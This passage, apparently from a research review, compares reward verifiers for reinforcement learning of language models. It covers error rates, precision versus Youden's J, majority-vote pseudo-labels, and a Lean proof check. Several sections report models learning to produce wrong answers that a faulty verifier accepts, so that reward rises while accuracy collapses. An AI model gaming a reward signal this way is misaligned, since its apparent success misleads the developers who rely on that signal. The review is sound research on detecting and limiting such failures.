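J does not explain every result with random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study they cite, completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the benchmark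 before, because it could fill in the rest of more than half the problems when given 60% of their text.

### Maximizing precision or J

Researchers disagree over whether developers should prioritise precision or J. Gupta and Joshi cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* in support of precision and Rad and colleagues in support of J. But according to the current text of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the paper's experiments do not establish a general preference for precision over recall.

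In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored it on 90 others by the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they randomly chose some groups of programs and reversed every test result in them. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without errors. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about 2 points. Given the confidence intervals, the true losses could be larger.

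They also trained the model with 25 combinations of false reject and false accept rates, once each. The table shows the best validation scores for nine of them.

| | 5% false accepts | 30% false accepts | 50% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% false rejects** | 89.2% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| **30% false rejects** | 90.0% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| **50% false rejects** | 89.6% | 88.8% | 78.1% |

With 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, the model scored 89.6%. With the two rates exchanged, it scored 87.8%. The 1.8-point difference is almost certainly chance, and it isn't evidence in favour of precision, because of how the errors were added. For each group, the code that added them decided at random whether to turn every pass into a fail and, independently, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If it did neither, the rewards stayed intact. If it did both, they were exactly reversed. If it did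 only one, every program in the group got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing about correctness from that group. With rates of 50% and 5%, in either order, 47.5% of groups stay intact, 2.5% are reversed and 50% give no information about correctness.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that low precision can do harm. In their tests on code, logic and mathematics, 20% to 78% of accepted responses were wrong, while at least 95.8% of rejections were right. They trained models only to avoid rejected responses, and ignored groups in which the verifier accepted nothing. This beat GRPO in nine of ten comparisons, and raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 48.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-4B. Models that vary their answers also tend to score higher on that measure, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that GRPO reduces variety, so false accepts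 may not explain the whole gap.

For random errors, the evidence favours choosing a verifier by its J within problems and, if two are about equal, preferring the one with fewer false accepts. A stronger reason to worry about false accepts is that a model can learn to produce them.

### Errors that do not average out

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors vary from one trace to the next, so correct verdicts outweigh them over many traces as long as J is positive. Other errors recur whenever the same question or the same kind of response comes up.

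Wrong answer keys are one example. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the model often answers 10 and the key also lists 10. The verifier then rejects every correct trace and accepts the model's usual mistake, so J is negative on that question, even if its average across questions is high. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. A statistical correction for random errors did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

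False accepts that the model can learn to produce are more dangerous than random errors or false rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems and tracked the training of two small models. Random errors and consistent false rejects mostly delayed learning, because the models found other ways to write correct answers. Some consistent false accepts stopped progress early, and others destroyed the models' ability to do the task. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% in one such case and 0.6% in another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

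The outcome of training depended on how often the model already produced the responses that the verifier wrongly accepted, how much extra reward those responses earned, and whether producing them interfered with solving the problem. The initial false accept rate did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when that rate was very low, and one pattern of errors caused a collapse while a related pattern with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

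Many false accepts in real verifiers are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that naturally passed some wrong programs but still had a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. The models had already made these mistakes before training, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, even though training rewarded these programs.

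The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the distinction between random and consistent errors comes only from experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

### Precision measured before training

A precision figure measured before training can become obsolete as the model changes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its verifier has a recall of 90% and a false accept rate of 5%. Precision is then 98% and J is 0.85. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts 95% of the time, precision falls to 69% and J to −0.05, even if the model is still right 70% of the time. Further training would then make the model worse. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the false accept rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

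The average reward can rise while the model gets worse. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 70.4% on real unit tests and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's average reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 87.1% and finished at 86.9%. The researchers did only one run with each judge and did not establish why the smaller one failed.

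A developer needs to keep measuring recall and the false accept rate during training, using new traces with gold labels. Gold labels can also supply some of the rewards. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite from Egashira and colleagues, learning that had plateaued was only delayed when a perfect verifier was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the responses that the faulty verifier accepted.

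### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (2025) introduced the majority-vote method that Liao and colleagues combined with a tool-based verifier. The method uses the model's most common answer as the label. At the start of training on the AIME 2024 competition, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

The rewards were more accurate than the labels because wrong answers rarely match each other. Suppose the correct answer is 42, and in ten attempts the model answers 17 twice, 42 once and seven other numbers once each. The label is the most common answer, 17, which is wrong. Training wrongly rewards two traces and wrongly rejects one, but it correctly rejects the other seven, so 70% of the rewards are right. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that feeds such rewards back to the model in its prompt, with 16.6% of the labels and 71.7% of the rewards correct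 on AIME 2024.

High reward accuracy is weak evidence of a useful training signal when most traces are wrong. In *TTRL*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 12.9% of the problems, so rejecting every trace would have made about 87% of the rewards correct. In the example with 42 and 17, recall is zero and two of the nine wrong traces earn a reward, so J is −0.22 and training pushes the model towards 17. The useful signal must come mostly from problems where the majority answer is correct.

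Training still raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 12.9% to 40.2%. Earlier exposure to the benchmark might explain some of the gain, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on a different mathematics benchmark, from 48.6% to 63.7%. Gains were smaller on harder problems. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on five levels of difficulty, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

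*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The first is that a small sample may favour an answer other than the model's most probable one, an error that more attempts would correct. The second is that the model's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case more attempts only make the wrong label more certain.

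Training can also turn a correct majority into a wrong one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models in that study lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. In another study they cite, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

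### A proof check on the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to majority voting. For each problem, the model writes eight traces, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and the candidate into a statement for the proof checker Lean, another checks the translation, and a third tries to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the traces with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If no proof succeeds, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers.

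On the training problems, this check had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language-model judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the false accepts mainly to bad translations rather than to Lean. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
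|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Lean check | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |

The Lean check almost matched gold labels on average, but the results differed on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on AIME 2024 with gold labels (18.3% against 13.8%) and higher on a test of general knowledge with the Lean check (50.0% against 45.1%).

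Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the check's high precision, but J may explain it equally well. If they measured the Lean check and the judge on the same answers, the Lean check has the higher J whenever more than about 36% of those answers are correct. When they raised the number of proof attempts from 1 to 16, recall rose from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85% and final accuracy was similar throughout. The similar accuracy fits their view that precision matters most, but also Rad and colleagues' prediction that a lower J only slows learning. Because precision hardly varied, we can't tell from this test what lower precision would do.

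Changing how unproved answers were rewarded made a large difference, even with the same proof check. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.2% when groups with an unproved majority answer received no reward, and 34.2% when that answer was rewarded. Under the formula in *JURY-RL*, the second version gives every trace the same reward as plain majority voting, yet plain majority voting averaged 41.4%. Either the two runs differed in some other way or chance partly determines which runs collapse, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

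The method also rewards every trace that reaches the proved answer, whatever its reasoning. It works only for problems that a program can state in Lean, which excludes most questions in law and medicine.
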